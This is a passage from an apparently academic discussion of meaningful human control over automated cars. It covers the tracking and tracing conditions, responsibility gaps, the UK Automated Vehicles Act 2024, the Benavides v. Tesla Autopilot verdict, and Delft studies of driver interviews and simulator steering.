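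The example also shows a weakness in the simple rule. The cyclist's intention to steer round the pothole is proximal, and the passenger's plan to reach the hospital is more distal. Taken literally, the rule would put his plan before her need for room. The law on passing cyclists corrects this, but only because legislators happened to cover the case. A reason's distance from the action does not measure its importance, so designers should use the scale to list and sort reasons, but they need another basis for ranking them.

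In a harder version, the passenger himself has a heart attack. Saving 1 minute and 43 seconds might then matter a great deal, but the distal norm of saving a life conflicts with the distal norm against endangering other people, and the scale does not rank them. Somebody has to decide before the trip how the car should respond. Legislators could allow a higher speed in medical emergencies, or designers could have the car call an ambulance and drive to meet it.

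Suryana and colleagues presented a related case to 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. In it, a passenger will be late for an important meeting unless the car keeps up its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast, on a road where solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing into the opposite lane. That lane is currently empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

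The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about traffic rules. From their answers, Suryana and colleagues developed a framework in which a car may depart from a rule, within limits, when strictly obeying it would undermine important values. This is in some tension with the demand that a car be able to comply with every rule. The experts differed in emphasis. One wanted cars to stop at red lights even without an immediate hazard, while another observed that a car aiming for zero risk might never move.

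Legislators can write exceptions into a rule that sometimes gives the wrong result, for instance to allow passing a slow cyclist when the road is clear. This would be better than letting each manufacturer decide when its cars may break the law, because other road users could then know what to expect. The interviews help identify reasons that designers might otherwise miss, and Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers into 13 categories, from environmental responsibility to comfort. But the researchers found the first interviewees through their own professional networks and others by referral, so the interviews are not good evidence of how cyclists, or the public, would rank those reasons.

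### Objections to the tracking condition

The most obvious objection, which the hospital case raises, is that the condition requires a car to respond to the relevant reasons without specifying whose reasons are relevant or which should prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this. They think the answer depends on the system and its circumstances, and that people can agree on the condition while disagreeing about whether a particular car meets it.

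A supporter can reply that direct control does not avoid the problem. A passenger with a steering wheel would have to weigh his own hurry against the cyclist's safety, and he is unlikely to be impartial. Tracking at least requires designers to make that choice openly and in advance. The objection still matters in practice, because a manufacturer could declare that the relevant reasons are the ones its cars already respond to. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, argues that designers need mechanisms to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. Without accepted ways to do both, two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same car.

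Another objection is that a system can track bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this too. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to her aims and to the battlefield features that matter to her, so they judge that it meets the tracking condition. The attack is unlawful, but she controls it and is to blame for it.

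This seems right. A getaway driver controls his car, and nobody would excuse him because his reasons for driving were bad. On this view, meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable but not sufficient. The verdict fits less clearly with a condition that requires response to *moral* reasons. If the commander's unlawful aim counts as a moral reason, the word "moral" excludes very little.

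The tracking condition may also seem too easy to satisfy, since a car that merely takes the woman to her chosen destination responds to her plan. If such general plans were enough, people could claim to control cars whose driving they neither understand nor influence.

The reply is that a car must respond to the relevant reasons along the whole scale, and the woman's reasons include her wish not to hit a van. The car in the 2016 crash did not do this, because its automation mistook a truck for part of the sky. It would have slowed if the driver had pressed the brake, so it responded to his proximal reasons, but his wish to arrive alive had no effect on what it did.

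By this standard, more automation can sometimes improve human control over a car. Software that recognised the truck and braked would have served the driver's reasons better than a pedal he did not use. But this reply depends on how closely a car must track human reasons to count as under control. If regulators set that threshold low, the problem of loose control returns.

### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify

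Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous because the word "reason" has two meanings. A *motivating reason* is what moves someone to act, and he describes it as a combination of a belief and a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anybody has noticed it.

In his example, a woman called Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. People can also know the facts and still misjudge what those facts justify. Veluwenkamp found that researchers who had developed the tracking condition since 2018 mostly described reasons as intentions, plans or other things that motivate people.

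For a car, the difference can determine whether someone is killed. Suppose the woman on the motorway tells her car to change lanes because she believes the next lane is empty, when there is a motorcycle in it. A car that tracks her motivating reason will pull out, but one that tracks the normative reasons will stay where it is, because the motorcycle is a decisive reason not to change lanes. She would presumably be grateful, even though the car overruled her.

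Motivating and normative reasons can each be proximal or distal. The woman's belief that the lane is empty gives her a proximal motivating reason, and the motorcycle is a proximal normative reason against acting on it. She can also be mistaken about distal reasons, for example if she is hurrying to a meeting that has been moved to tomorrow.

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition should count only normative reasons, because it takes much of its appeal from theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's. Under those theories, an addict who cannot stop taking drugs has an excuse. The addict responds to motivating reasons, since he wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy that desire. But he lacks control because he cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, such as keeping his job and his friends. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, he would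 be fully in control, and the theories could not explain why he is excused.

This argument is convincing, but it relies on a view of normative reasons rejected by some philosophers, who hold that a person's reasons always depend on what she wants or intends. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean what she would want under ideal conditions, so it would still be a mistake for a car to track her actual intentions. If they mean her actual desires, his conclusion does not follow so easily.

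His reading would probably change the verdict on the unlawful commander. If she has no normative reason to attack, a weapon that carries out her wishes tracks only what motivates her, so it fails the condition. The word "moral" would then affect which cases meet the condition, but the reading would also imply that the weapon is not under meaningful human control when it does exactly what she wants.

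In practice, engineers cannot consult normative reasons directly and have to rely on what legislators, passengers or interviewed experts believe those reasons to be. Suryana and colleagues adopt Veluwenkamp's distinction between the two and say they are looking for normative reasons, but their interviews recorded expert opinion about them. Such opinions are a sensible place to start, but everyone involved could be wrong, including the car's owner and its designers, so designers need some way to discover and correct mistakes.

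### When everybody has the same reasons

If cars should track normative reasons, there is a further problem about who is responsible for what they do. Veluwenkamp distinguishes reasons that belong to particular people from reasons that everyone shares. If a man should visit a woman because she is *his* mother, the reason is *agent-relative*, and his neighbour does not have it. If he should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, the reason is *agent-neutral*, and anyone whose visit would produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason. Classical utilitarians, who think people should always maximise happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, and many other philosophers think that at least some are.

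Veluwenkamp's argument runs as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this part.
4. So the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

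He supports the first step with the example of a military drone. Suppose the drone counted as under meaningful human control if it always chose the option with the fewest casualties. That is a worthy aim, but if the drone killed someone unjustly, this account would give no way to determine who was responsible. For the second step, he quotes researchers who hold that drivers are responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it responds to their intentions.

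Suppose a self-driving car on the way to the hospital comes up behind a cyclist, who could be badly hurt if the car doesn't slow down. If the risk to the cyclist is an agent-neutral reason to slow down, it is equally a reason for the passenger, the engineer and the legislator. When the car slows, it is responding to a reason they all share, so we cannot tell from its behaviour who is in control.

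Veluwenkamp describes three ways forward. One is for supporters of the tracking condition to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject several well-known moral theories, which is a lot to give up for a design requirement. Another is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are states of a person's mind, but supporters would then lose the backing of the theories of responsibility, and cars would have to act on people's mistakes.

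He prefers to stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and the relevant facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible.

This is the most plausible of the three, and one argument for it does not depend on agent-neutral reasons. A good car responds to reasons that belong to the cyclist in particular, such as her wish to get home to her children, yet nobody would conclude that she is responsible for what the car does. So the fact that a car tracks one person's reasons does not imply that this person controls the car or should answer for what it does.

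But Veluwenkamp's solution ties the tracking condition less closely to *human* control. Normative reasons are facts, and a car could respond to them better than any person does, even to facts that nobody has noticed. The car would then be a good driver, but this wouldn't show that anyone controls it. The human part of meaningful human control would depend mainly on whether some person understands what the car can do and accepts responsibility for it.

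## Who can answer for what the car does

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's other requirement, the *tracing condition*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using a system must understand its capabilities and their own responsibility for its effects. The condition develops the familiar idea that people can be responsible for an event they could no longer prevent when it happened.

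### From a drunk driver to a chain of people

A man who drives home drunk and hits a pedestrian may be too impaired to steer properly or understand what is happening. Most people still hold him responsible, because he was sober when he chose to drink and knew he would be driving. His responsibility *traces back* to that choice. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, tracing can also clear a driver. If somebody secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, responsibility traces back to that person instead.

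When the woman on the motorway looks up from her phone, it may be too late to stop before hitting the van, so her responsibility depends on what she did earlier. Under partial automation, she is at least partly responsible because she chose to read a message. Under conditional automation, responsibility traces back to the people who decided that the car could drive without her attention, rather than to her.

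Unlike the drunk driver's case, which involves one person at two times, a self-driving car involves many people and a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea with the example of an airline pilot whose cockpit automation prevents him from avoiding a collision. Before flying, he should have checked whether the system would let him do what he ought to do, or had somebody else check. If he didn't, he may be responsible for the collision even though he could not prevent it at the time. But every pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them did the job badly, responsibility may trace back to that person.

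Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy. This duty seems even more important for cars, because drivers have neither a pilot's training nor a team of inspectors. A driver cannot tell by looking at her car that its software often overlooks stationary vehicles, so somebody has to tell her in words she will understand and in a place where she will see them.

In full, the condition requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system:

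1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

This corresponds to Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process behind an action be the person's own. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons that are somebody else's. Similarly, a car could respond well to reasons and still be outside meaningful human control because no one both understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

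### Why one person needs both kinds of understanding

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon, because they have too little training or experience with it. Nobody intends any misuse, but there is still a responsibility gap, because no single person both understands the weapon's limits and recognizes their own responsibility for its use.

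A car manufacturer can create the same situation. Suppose its engineers know from testing that their partial automation often fails to detect stationary vehicles at motorway speeds. Before a driver can switch the system on, she must accept terms that make her responsible for any crash. She accepts them, but believes the car would stop for a stationary van.

| Person | Knows that the car may miss a stopped van | Expects to answer for a crash |
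|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | No |
| Driver | No | Yes |

A court could find the driver liable under these terms. But the engineer, who knows enough to prevent the crash, has little motive to do so. An engineer who expected to answer for crashes might restrict the system to lower speeds. The driver has a motive to prevent the crash but doesn't know about the system's weakness, and might watch the road more carefully if told about it. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing is mainly meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and only secondarily to find someone to blame afterwards.

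The manufacturer could tell drivers about the automation's limits, but many drivers on the test track crashed even though the researchers had done this. In a focus group held by Delft researchers, 11 Dutch driving examiners complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that buyers understand their cars' assistance features. They also thought it unrealistic to teach drivers to monitor automation, because this would take extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has. It is probably easier to give the engineers a reason to care about crashes than to teach every driver what they know.

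The words "in a position to understand" make the condition easier to satisfy than it looks. Engineers who can see the test results and consult a lawyer are arguably in a position to understand both the car's weaknesses and their own responsibility. If that were enough, almost every manufacturer would meet the condition, including the one in the example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven must want something stricter, since they say a system can be outside meaningful human control when commanders do not feel that its actions are theirs, however strict their legal duties are.

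A person can know what a system does without knowing how each part works, so someone could meet even a strict version of the condition, although no individual understands all the software in a modern car, especially software that has learned from data. An engineer who knows how often the car misses stationary vehicles, in what conditions and at what speeds, knows enough to decide whether to restrict it. If nobody has measured this, nobody understands the car's capabilities in the relevant sense, so the condition is not met.

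### Scoring a partly automated car

In 2019, Simeon Calvert and colleagues at Delft turned the tracing condition into a scoring procedure called an *evaluation cascade*. Assessors score everybody who might control the car on four aspects, from 0 to 5, and keep the highest score that any person achieves on each aspect. They then work down the list, and if an aspect scores higher than the one above it, they lower it to match. The last figure is the overall result, so it equals the lowest of the four scores they kept.

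The researchers applied this to a car that either a person or its computer can drive.

| Aspect | Score after comparison with the aspect above |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something exerts operational control | 5 |
| A human is involved | 4 |
| That human understands the system and can use it | 2 |
| That human understands their moral responsibility for it | 2 |

Something is clearly steering the car and a human is clearly involved, but the third aspect falls short because nobody understands well enough how the system works in practice and what effects it has. The overall result is 2 out of 5. Neither better steering nor a more forceful reminder that the driver is responsible would improve it, because the fourth score cannot exceed the third.

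The scores are subjective, so two panels of assessors might reach different results. A more serious flaw is that the procedure takes the highest score for each aspect, so the different kinds of understanding can come from different people. The following scores for the manufacturer in the previous example are invented.

| Aspect | Engineer | Driver | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the system | 5 | 1 | 5 |
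| Understands their responsibility | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If the first two aspects scored 5 and 4 as before, this car would score 4 out of 5 overall, even though no single person meets the tracing condition. Assessors could correct this by taking each person's lower score on the other two aspects, then using the highest of those. The engineer and the driver would each get 1, so the car would also score 1.

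### Four kinds of responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that we can normally blame people for an outcome only if they could have predicted and controlled it, which is difficult when a machine learns its behaviour from data. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that this is only one of four gaps, because "responsibility" covers several things.

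| Gap | What is missing | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A conditionally automated car hits a van that it took for open road. The driver was allowed to look away, and the engineers had tested the car carefully. |
| Moral accountability | Anyone involved who can explain what happened to those affected | A cyclist asks the owner of a car why it swerved at her. The owner has no idea, and the manufacturer's engineers cannot tell from their software. |
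| Public accountability | An official who can explain the system to the public | A city council asks its transport director why driverless taxis keep blocking fire engines. The company that runs them will not share its data. |
| Active responsibility | People who are able and motivated to meet their obligations | A supervising driver tries to watch the road for an hour, but her attention fades. No engineer thinks it is their job to find out whether drivers can do this. |

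The examples are invented, but each shows a failure that could occur without the others. In the first, the engineers might be able to explain exactly what went wrong even though nobody deserves blame. In the last, there may not have been a crash yet.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise attempts to solve the whole problem with a single measure. Software that explains its decisions would help the cyclist get an answer, but it would not keep the supervising driver alert. New liability rules could determine who pays for the van without giving the council any information about the taxis. Some lawyers have proposed treating artificial intelligence as a legal person that can be liable for harm, but this would fill only the gap in liability.

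### When the nearest person takes the blame

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, but in other cases people may blame somebody who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash and absorbing the force. Similarly, when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

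Suppose a partially automated car drives normally for an hour, then steers towards a barrier one second before impact. The driver is watching the road but reacts too late. The police record that she was in charge of the car and failed to prevent the crash. Both statements are true, but she could not have done much better, and the police do not mention the people who chose to rely on her reactions.

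Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an example that helps explain why it is unfair to blame a driver who had too little time to intervene. A captain tells a traveller, Jim, to choose one prisoner to die, and threatens to kill all the prisoners if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, because he created the situation in which Jim had only terrible options. Engineers don't intend to kill anyone, but they also create the situations in which drivers have to choose, and may leave them only a second to do it.

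Not every operator who takes the blame is in a moral crumple zone. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, but she was streaming a television show when she could have been watching the road. As with the drunk driver, some blame is fair if the operator had an earlier chance to avoid the danger and knew enough to take it. It is much less fair to blame a driver for a lapse of attention that most people would have had in her place.

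The same distinction applies to the rule, common in today's traffic law, that the driver of a partially automated car is always responsible. Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, accept that this rule may work for now but do not think it can last. They doubt it is reasonable to expect a "passenger" to take the wheel at any moment, and the rule also conflicts with the purpose of automation, which is to let people read or work. They suggest that governments, manufacturers and road authorities go through possible failures together before the cars are on the road and ask who would be responsible for each.

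### Whether the gaps are real

Veluwenkamp lists Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) and Daniel Tigard (2020) among the philosophers who deny that technology creates responsibility gaps. Peter Königs (2022) has contributed to a separate debate about whether such gaps would be a problem in themselves if they existed.

One argument that there are no responsibility gaps starts with the people who approve the car. Suppose they know that it will miss one stopped vehicle in every 10 million and decide that this is safe enough. If that rate is too high, they are to blame for accepting it. If the rate is acceptable, nobody is to blame for the crash with the van because nobody did anything wrong, and the crash is a misfortune, like one caused by a hidden flaw in a carefully inspected bolt.

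This is a good argument when somebody has measured the failure rate, understood it and accepted responsibility for it, as the tracing condition requires. But if the engineers assume the driver will catch the car's mistakes, and the driver assumes there are none to catch, nobody has made the decision on which the argument depends. The argument therefore shows how to avoid a responsibility gap, but it does not show that gaps never occur.

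Gaps in active responsibility are worth worrying about because if nobody has both the ability and the motive to prevent the next crash, more people are likely to die than necessary. Gaps in culpability do not seem to warrant the same worry. If driverless cars killed 100 people a year with nobody at fault, and human drivers would have killed 1,000, many of them through drunkenness or speeding, it would be strange to prefer human drivers because there would be more people to blame.

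Veluwenkamp adds that meaningful human control would matter even if there were no responsibility gaps. Somebody would always be responsible, but it might be the wrong person, as in the moral crumple zone, so designers would still need to ensure that the right person had the necessary control.

### Whether compensation would be enough

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed in 2015 that the users of self-driving cars are responsible as a group, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. This idea is attractive because users who behave the same way impose the same small risk on others, and only luck determines whose car hits someone. If 100,000 users caused one death a year and the compensation was £2 million, each user would pay £20 a year. Nobody would have to prove that a particular user had done anything wrong.

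Such a scheme would spare injured people years of arguing with a manufacturer about software. It could also encourage safety, because manufacturers would have a financial reason to improve their cars if the insurer charged more for models that crashed more often.

But prices respond only after enough crashes to show a pattern, whereas an engineer may know about a fault before the first one. Paying compensation also leaves the cyclist and the city council without an explanation. And if a company knew about a dangerous fault and ignored it, most people would think it had done something worse than incur a cost. Compensation without fault is therefore a good way to pay for crashes that nobody could reasonably have prevented, but it shouldn't replace finding out whether a crash was preventable.

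Users may also object to paying for risks they do not control. A driver who buys a car chooses to expose other people to some danger, but she cannot inspect its software. Charging manufacturers would do more to motivate the people who can change the car, although they would probably pass much of the cost on to buyers.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle responsibility before self-driving cars become common. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, according to a law firm's overview on the legal news site Mondaq. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring the road in order to intervene immediately. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

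Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A person who may have to take over during part of a journey, the *user-in-charge*, is immune from liability for what the vehicle does while it is driving itself. If the woman on the motorway were in such a car and it misread the van, she would not be responsible for the crash.

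The immunity has limits. It does not cover tampering with the automation or using it inappropriately, or offences unrelated to how the vehicle moves. It also ends if the car issues a *transition demand*, the Act's term for a takeover request, and the transition period runs out. The government must set requirements that ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand;
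- the period is long enough for that person to prepare to take control;
- the car drives safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives another alert when the period ends; and
- the car deals safely with a person who has not taken over by then.

These rules address much of Elish's concern, because the law does not blame a person for the car's mistakes while she is allowed to look away. But a user-in-charge who takes the wheel just before the deadline may be fully responsible while she is still working out what is around her. A long transition period would reduce this risk, though courts may also have to consider how recently the driver took over.

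An injured person can receive compensation before these questions are settled. Under an earlier law, in force since 2021, the vehicle's insurer pays first when an automated vehicle causes an accident, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act also comes close to tracing in one respect. The government can require a self-driving entity to share safety information and to appoint a named individual responsible for that information. If the company gives false or misleading information, the individual is deemed to have committed an equivalent offence unless they can show that they exercised due diligence. That individual therefore has a personal reason to find out how the car performs, but the company is responsible for the driving.

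Many of the Act's provisions were not yet in force in early 2026, and the government still had to publish much of the detailed guidance. In December 2025 it asked for views on several parts of the framework, with a deadline of 5 March 2026. Companies including Waymo and Wayve planned trials in London during 2026, but no court has yet tested the immunity in a case about a serious crash under the full scheme.

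### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash six years after it happened. The case involved Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out what happened and which facts the two sides disputed.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62 (100 kilometres per hour). He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction and struck a parked SUV, which hit a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

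The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched off and displayed a visual alert, but McGee was looking at the floor. The car was then about 46 metres from the SUV and needed 48 to stop (assuming the same braking as in the motorway example), so even an instant reaction would not quite have prevented the collision. But if McGee had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

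McGee's testimony shows how hard it can be to establish what a driver understands. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that he was responsible for driving safely and that Autopilot would not stop at stop signs. But he also believed that it would stop for a parked car. He therefore understood his responsibility but knew only part of what he needed to know about the system.

Tesla had information that he lacked. The car recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he owned it. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car in park and then continued with Autopilot. Tesla did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system. Its manual warned that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane county road.

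Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case without a trial. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. According to Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, she held that McGee's admission that he drove unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The failure-to-warn claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that designers have a duty to make it reasonably easy to check what a system can do.

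Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports that on 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies a total of roughly $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed a total of $243 million. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by a law firm that defends companies, describes this as the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

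Juries do not publish detailed reasons, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors accepted the two main arguments about design, that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and that it should have done more to keep drivers attentive. One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that in the last five seconds McGee was in a better position than Tesla to prevent the crash. The verdict is consistent with that, because Tesla's opportunities to prevent it came long before, when the company decided where Autopilot would work and how to respond to the strikeouts.

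It is less certain that different decisions would have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that restricting where Autopilot worked would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Tesla argued after the trial that the car had no defect and that McGee alone caused the crash.

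Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company with a small share of the blame for a crash may still have committed serious misconduct. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

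The British Act would have given McGee no immunity, because Autopilot needs a driver to monitor the road and so could not qualify as self-driving. It might have affected what Tesla told its customers, because promoting a vehicle as self-driving without authorisation is an offence under the Act. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there is no evidence that he saw it.

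Britain's clear division of responsibility therefore applies only once the driver no longer has a duty to watch the road. While the driver still has that duty, an American court can consider the whole history of a crash and divide the blame in proportion, but in this case the verdict took more than six years, and the result may still change. The prospect of large damages gives Tesla as a company a reason to act on what its cars record about inattentive drivers, but it does not ensure that any particular person there reads those records and considers it their job to respond.

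## Tests of meaningful control in cars and driving software

George McGee's understanding of Autopilot was revealed in court, years after the crash in Key Largo. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have looked for ways to check earlier whether a car responds to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and whether some person understands it and can answer for it (tracing). They have analysed interviews with drivers, put volunteers in a simulator, scored planned paths with a formula, and tested the kind of AI models that could one day choose a car's manoeuvres.

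### What Tesla drivers reported

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, drew on 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both partially automated systems. The interviews averaged 78 minutes. The researchers left out four in German to avoid translation errors and analysed the other 99.

To assess tracking, the researchers looked at four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and corrective steering that keeps the car in its lane. They used a program to search the transcripts for passages about these features. To represent the manufacturer's expectations, they judged whether the feature had behaved as Tesla's specifications describe. To represent the driver's expectations, they judged whether the driver expressed a sense of safety and trust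 or the opposite.

Lane keeping and blind spot monitoring met both sets of expectations in more than 80 per cent of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a more mixed record. One driver said the car braked for a vehicle that the driver had not seen stop. Others complained of "phantom braking", in which the car brakes with nothing in its way, or said the car would have driven over a piece of wood on the highway. Sometimes a feature worked as specified but the driver still felt unsafe, for example when the car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. Drivers never praised a feature in a passage where it failed to work as specified.

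Counting trust as a sign of tracking is risky, because a high score could mean that the car serves its driver well, that the driver has stopped checking, or both. One driver, whose comments counted in favour of lane keeping, said of staying in lane, "I just simply don't even think about it anymore." This driver claimed to watch the road ahead more closely as a result, which may be true. But on the test track described earlier, only drivers with high trust crashed into the object in front of them.

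For tracing, Suryana and colleagues took the driver as the person who must answer for the car, because Tesla's terms say so. They derived three criteria from Tesla's instructions:

- **Knowledge:** staying alert and keeping both hands on the wheel.
- **Capability:** being prepared to correct the car.
- **Moral awareness:** accepting responsibility for operating it.

Drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently, and how well they met the criteria also varied with their confidence and with whether they used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta. This is useful evidence about how people supervise, but the "knowledge" criterion measures obedience more than understanding. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing that the car may miss a parked vehicle. Because the researchers began with the person Tesla had named, their test could not show that an engineer would have been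 a better choice.

The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. The researchers recruited participants through Tesla groups on social media and by referral, and Tesla had admitted drivers to the Beta programme partly based on their safety scores. Because the participants were active users, the sample probably left out people who had given up on the system.

### Feeling safe when the car does something else

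In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, an earlier analysis of the same 99 interviews, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) defined tracking differently. They asked whether the car had done what the driver wanted when it accelerated, braked, changed lanes or kept its lane, and compared this with whether the driver felt safe and trusted the car. The totals below add up their counts for the four tasks, so one driver may appear several times.

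| What the driver expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

The pattern is strong, but both measures came from the same passages. A driver who explains why a manoeuvre felt unsafe will nearly always describe something she did not want the car to do, so the zero in the table is not surprising.

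The 13 exceptions in the first row are more informative. Seven concerned braking. One driver kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked manually whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast. Both felt safe because they could override the car. Supporters of direct control can fairly cite this as evidence that drivers value the override. But a stop sign is visible from a distance, and a driver who brakes in time there may still react too slowly to a van stopped past a bend.

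Another four exceptions concerned lane changes. One driver described the car moving into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues counted this as a failure to track because the car had not done what the driver expected. Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition should count only normative reasons. By that standard, the lane change could count as successful tracking, because the driver wanted to save time and the other lane was faster.

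The definition of tracking also affects the overall result. Some drivers felt safe without tracking when it meant that the car did what the driver wanted, but none did in the later study, where it meant that the car met Tesla's specifications. The two studies looked at different functions, which may explain part of the difference, but both used the same interviews. Researchers therefore have to specify which reasons they are counting before "the car tracks its driver's reasons" has a clear meaning as a measurement.

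### Sharing the wheel or trading control

Interviews depend on memory, but in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) recorded what drivers did and asked them about it minutes later. They compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. Under *haptic shared control*, both steer at the same time, and the driver feels the car's steering as a push in her hands. Under *traded control*, steering switches between them. The automation stopped steering as soon as the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, and gradually resumed once she had eased off for more than a second.

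The 24 volunteers, aged 23 to 36, came from Delft's student and research community. They wore virtual reality headsets and drove along a winding rural road at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour, with a steering wheel but no working pedals. To overtake slower traffic, they had to move into the oncoming lane. After one manual trial, each person drove four trials in each mode, in random order. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told the volunteers that the automation might make such mistakes.

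After each trial, the volunteers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had enough control, that the car understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. The simulator recorded their reaction times, their steering and the shortest *time to collision*, which is how soon the car would have hit the motorcyclist on its current course.

Drivers reacted sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations), steered with less force and kept a longer time to collision under shared control than under traded control. They also tended to give higher ratings for control, safety and trust, but the researchers had not predicted this and treat it as something to test again. The difference in reaction times may be partly due to how they were measured. Under shared control, the measurement ended when the driver's force on the wheel began to oppose the car's, while under traded control it ended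 when authority changed hands.

Slower reactions were associated with higher ratings of felt control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. There was no clear relationship between felt control and time to collision, so drivers who came closer to hitting the motorcyclist did not reliably report less control.

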